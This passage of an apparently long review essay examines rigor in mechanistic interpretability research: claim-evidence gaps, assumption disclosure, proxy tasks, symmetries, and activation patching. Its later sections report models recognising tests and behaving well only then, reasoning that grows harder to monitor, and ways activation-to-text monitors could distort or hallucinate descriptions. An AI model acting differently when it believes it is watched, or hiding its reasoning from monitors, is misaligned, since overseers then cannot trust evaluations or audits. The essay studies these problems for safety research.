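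Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5 per cent had a gap, and 12.4 per cent had a gap of two rungs, typically because a paper reported a probing result as what the model "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64 per cent, and applied papers had the lowest, 35 per cent.

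These figures depend heavily on how the claims were classified. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gaps came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims, while people wrote the definitions, reviewed worked examples and arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven models then classified all the claims again. Their agreement on the rung of a claim's language was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across the models. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9 per cent of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt instead of in an interactive session.

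A more basic problem is that "encodes" is classified inconsistently. The codebook puts it on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. When a probing result is reported this way, the claim is two rungs above its evidence under the codebook but on the same rung under the checklist. The two also differ on interchange interventions, which the codebook treats as interventional evidence and the checklist as counterfactual. It is hard to blame other researchers for loose wording if the people who propose the vocabulary can't apply it consistently.

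The study does support the modest conclusion that readers can easily take many claims to mean more than the experiments show. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. In one paper they analysed, the researchers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered a learned algorithm. This wording was coded as too strong, although several groups have replicated the result.

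### A rule for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule modelled on econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions behind it near the start of a paper. Under their rule, authors would:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
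2. Name the identification strategy behind a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The rule is meant to prevent what Lin and Liu call "validation metric substitution", in which a good score takes the place of an argument that the score supports the causal claim. For instance, a large effect from activation patching shows that the patched components can change the output, but not that the change went through the proposed circuit, because patching might have activated a normally dormant parallel pathway. Steering with an SAE feature shows that the feature has an effect, but not that the dictionary is unique. Lin and Liu cite Patrick Leask and others (2025),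 who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. This finding calls into question an assumption that earlier SAE papers had relied on but not stated.

Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten papers, which they selected by hand to cover four areas of interpretability. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the claim, but three did a partial sensitivity check. One person coded the papers.

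They then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no such sections. This second result is weak evidence, because the coders saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and research area, which wouldn't normally show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The number of papers that substitute a validation score for an identification argument is 19 of 30 using the more lenient judgement wherever the coders disagreed, and 26 using the harsher one. The coders' agreement beyond chance was 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper discloses its assumptions. Under the lenient count, all six SAE papers substituted a score for an argument, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier papers that had exposed illusions in patching.

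Lin and Liu illustrate the rule with the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The rule would have required Kevin Wang and colleagues to state three assumptions: that their circuit covers every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel ones, and that the difference between logits captures the behaviour. This list is useful, but the example is a little unfair. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads themselves, so their paper contains evidence against the first two assumptions, although it does not label it as such. Lin and Liu also criticise them for ignoring a concern that other researchers did not publish until a year later.

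Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu answer that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so engineers can avoid it by describing what they did. Others may say that formal disclosure is premature, but Lin and Liu respond that authors need only state what their experiments already assume. They admit that the disclosure sections could become boilerplate, and they rely on reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. This reliance may be the rule's main practical weakness, since their own two coders often disagreed about what counts as disclosure.

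### Judging methods by results

The most influential opposing view comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a "North Star", a meaningful goal for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on a proxy task that gives objective feedback. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers more confident of progress towards the North Star. One of their examples is working out the hidden goal of a model that researchers have trained to have one. On this view, a method that keeps passing such tests doesn't need a theorem about uniqueness.

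Their experience with SAEs helped to persuade Nanda and colleagues. They spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a somewhat lower error meant for understanding a model. They say they learned far more from proxy tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but found that these classifiers generally didn't.

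Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the real goal, and that this is itself an identifiability requirement. They see the SAE classifiers as an example of this failure, because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over to new data. In their view, identifiability theory makes such failures predictable.

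This reply is right about what a proxy has to do, but it gives the theory too much credit for the SAE result. The DeepMind team found the problem by running the test. They might have learned from a theorem that the features weren't unique, but non-unique features can still make good classifiers, so they couldn't have predicted the test result from it. And the pragmatic criterion already includes checking whether success on the proxy is evidence about the goal.

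Their main example involves both approaches. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

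The estimand here is presumably how often the model would misbehave if it didn't think it was being tested. The experiment measures how often it misbehaves after someone subtracts a particular vector. These are the same only if subtracting it removes all of the model's awareness of being tested and changes nothing else. The true rate could be higher than 8 per cent if some awareness remains, or lower if the subtraction also weakens the model's caution. Subtracting other vectors of the same length would help distinguish these cases.

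The exact figure may not matter much for this decision, though. The result gave auditors good reason to distrust the 0 per cent, and they could act on that without knowing whether the vector was unique. An identifiability analysis becomes more valuable if someone wants to quote the 8 per cent as the model's real rate of misbehaviour.

Proxies are also subject to Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the DeepMind post, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal. Researchers can guard against this by changing the proxy regularly, or by stating which other explanations of success remain possible. The second defence is similar to what Joshi and colleagues ask for.

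### Starting from symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, agree that interpretability needs formal foundations, but object that existing definitions don't explain how to test a model for interpretability or how to design an interpretable one. They propose to define interpretability by symmetries instead, and hypothesise that four are enough. They also want a single account of interventions and counterfactuals as Bayesian inversion, which means reasoning backwards from outcomes to what produced them.

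A symmetry is a set of transformations that leaves something unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a later paper that takes a similar approach, gives the example of f(z) = |z|, whose output stays the same when z changes sign. The ambiguities in this field, such as rotating an activation's coordinates or reordering an SAE's entries, are also symmetries.

The two approaches study the same transformations. Identifiability theory characterizes which ones the evidence fails to exclude, while the symmetry approach specifies which ones should not affect an explanation. Reordering an SAE's features should make no difference to someone reading it, but a rotation that mixes tense with sentiment should. If the evidence allows that rotation, neither approach can resolve the ambiguity without more data or another assumption.

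Joshi and colleagues treat the symmetry view as complementary, but they have two reservations. The view doesn't yet explain how violating a symmetry would make an existing method fail. And if researchers choose symmetries to suit human readers, they may miss structure that affects the model's behaviour but has no convenient human description. The second reservation also applies to some CRL methods, since people choose the pairs, filters and classes that those methods learn from.

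### Assumptions that nobody can test

A more practical objection, which is fair to many of the theorems, is that the required assumptions may be impossible to check in a large model. Nobody can test every set of 80 directions in an SAE for linear independence, and other conditions concern the hidden variables behind text, which nobody observes. A paper that lists ten such assumptions may look more rigorous without being any more reliable.

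Lin and Liu's rule allows for this to some extent, because authors can describe a finding that would count against an assumption, or work out what would follow if the assumption were false. Suppose we estimate a direction for positive sentiment in the restaurant reviews by averaging the differences within pairs of reviews. We suspect that some pairs also shift from food to service, but don't know how many. If the topic moves one unit in 10 per cent of the pairs, the average is (1, 0.1) and the direction is off by about 6 degrees. At 50 per cent it is off by about 27 degrees. Even without knowing the true share, a reader can judge how large it would have to be to change the conclusion.

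Some assumptions can be tested, such as those about which concepts change separately. In defending identifiability, Joshi and colleagues emphasise that researchers can use it to determine which assumption to verify and which failure to expect if that assumption is false. This is an advantage for assumptions about variation in the data. For assumptions about an unobserved mixing function, the theorem mainly explains why a method might work, and researchers have to test whether it does with experiments on new data.

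### Rerunning the network

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In medicine, for example, a doctor who gives a patient a drug can't see what would have happened to that patient without it. But a researcher with access to a network's weights can run the same prompt again and change one activation.

Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have written if its layer-5 activation had been the one for "The Colosseum is in".

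- **Abduction:** infer the background conditions that explain the observed run.
- **Action:** set the layer-5 activation to the Colosseum value.
- **Prediction:** compute the output with those background conditions held fixed.

They argue that activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks a structural model of the background conditions. A patient's background conditions include genes, diet and much else that nobody recorded, but a transformer's are the prompt, the weights and, if the program samples its next token at random, the random number it used. The researcher has all of these, so the first step is trivial. The third is an ordinary run of the program, and its output is what the model would have written under the patch.

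When an experimenter disables the main heads in GPT-2's name circuit, the backup heads partly take over. The experimenter must still choose whether to allow this or freeze the backup heads at their original values. The two reruns measure different effects and may produce different names. A paper should say which it used, but this choice of estimand doesn't call for more evidence. Joshi and colleagues leave open the related question of when patching in transformers coincides with a true counterfactual. It seems to always do so for an intervention on specified activations, with the prompt and random numbers held fixed.

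The difficulty comes back when the question is about a concept instead of an activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for how harmful a request is and the second for how much it is about weapons, and the model refuses if their sum is above 0.5. The model refuses a request with activation (3, 1). Would it have complied if it had represented the request as harmless? If we set only the first number to 0, the sum is 1 and the model still refuses. If we copy in the whole activation from a harmless request about cooking, (0, 0), the model complies. Both reruns are exact, and both make the request "harmless" in some sense, but they give opposite answers. To choose between them, we need to know whether the second number is part of representing a request as harmful.

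So the problem is naming the high-level variable, and more reruns of the same kind won't solve it. Identifiability theory addresses this problem through alignment maps, equivalence classes and data in which concepts vary separately. Joshi and colleagues come close to this conclusion in an appendix, where they write that even counterfactual evidence doesn't justify the claim that layer 5 "encodes location". If so, "encodes" doesn't belong on the third rung, where their codebook puts it, or on any other rung, because it is a claim that a particular name fits a particular set of numbers.

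Their position survives this objection because they already distinguish a mismatch between rungs from a failure of identification. But failure of identification deserves more emphasis, because a researcher who follows only the ladder could run perfect counterfactual experiments on a direction and still be wrong about what it represents.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced a change of direction at Anthropic similar to the one at DeepMind. The team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

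Much of the urgency comes from the need to monitor models. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It already bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

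*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

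Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable. As with any autoencoder, if the first model consistently swapped "test" and "real conversation" and the second model swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good. A complete swap is unlikely, because both models start out knowing English. Smaller distortions are more plausible, such as a description that adds a false but harmless detail, or that carries information in its phrasing instead of its meaning. Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly warns that the model writing the descriptions can hallucinate the thoughts that someone wants to monitor.

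Fraser-Taliente and colleagues respond to this risk by checking their case studies with independent methods, and they find that descriptions become more informative during training. Identifiability suggests that auditors could also train several describers from different starting models and see which statements appear in all their descriptions of an activation. Statements that appear in only one set of descriptions are poor grounds for an accusation. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the describers began as copies of the same model, since they could share the same mistakes.

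Auditors could also test the names by changing only the phrase "the user is testing me" in a description to "the user needs help" and having the second model turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations to the original activation should make the model behave as it does in a real conversation. If the behavior doesn't change, the phrase may describe something the model doesn't use, or the edit may have missed the part of the activation that matters.

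How much of this is necessary depends on the monitor's job. An alarm that sends suspicious conversations to a human reviewer needs only an association between the descriptions and misbehaviour that continues to hold after deployment. Its operators can measure false alarms and missed cases without knowing whether the descriptions are true. An investigation after an incident needs more than an association. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which circumstances drove its decision. A description can predict bad behaviour without correctly naming what the model was representing or identifying what caused its decision, so prediction alone can't support these claims.

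The choice of data also matters. In a describer's training data, every conversation in which the model suspects a test might also look artificial. "This looks artificial" and "I am being tested" would then allow equally good reconstructions, and an auditor couldn't tell from the descriptions which one the model represented. Separating them would require realistic conversations that the model has another reason to think are tests, and artificial-looking ones that it has reason to think are real.
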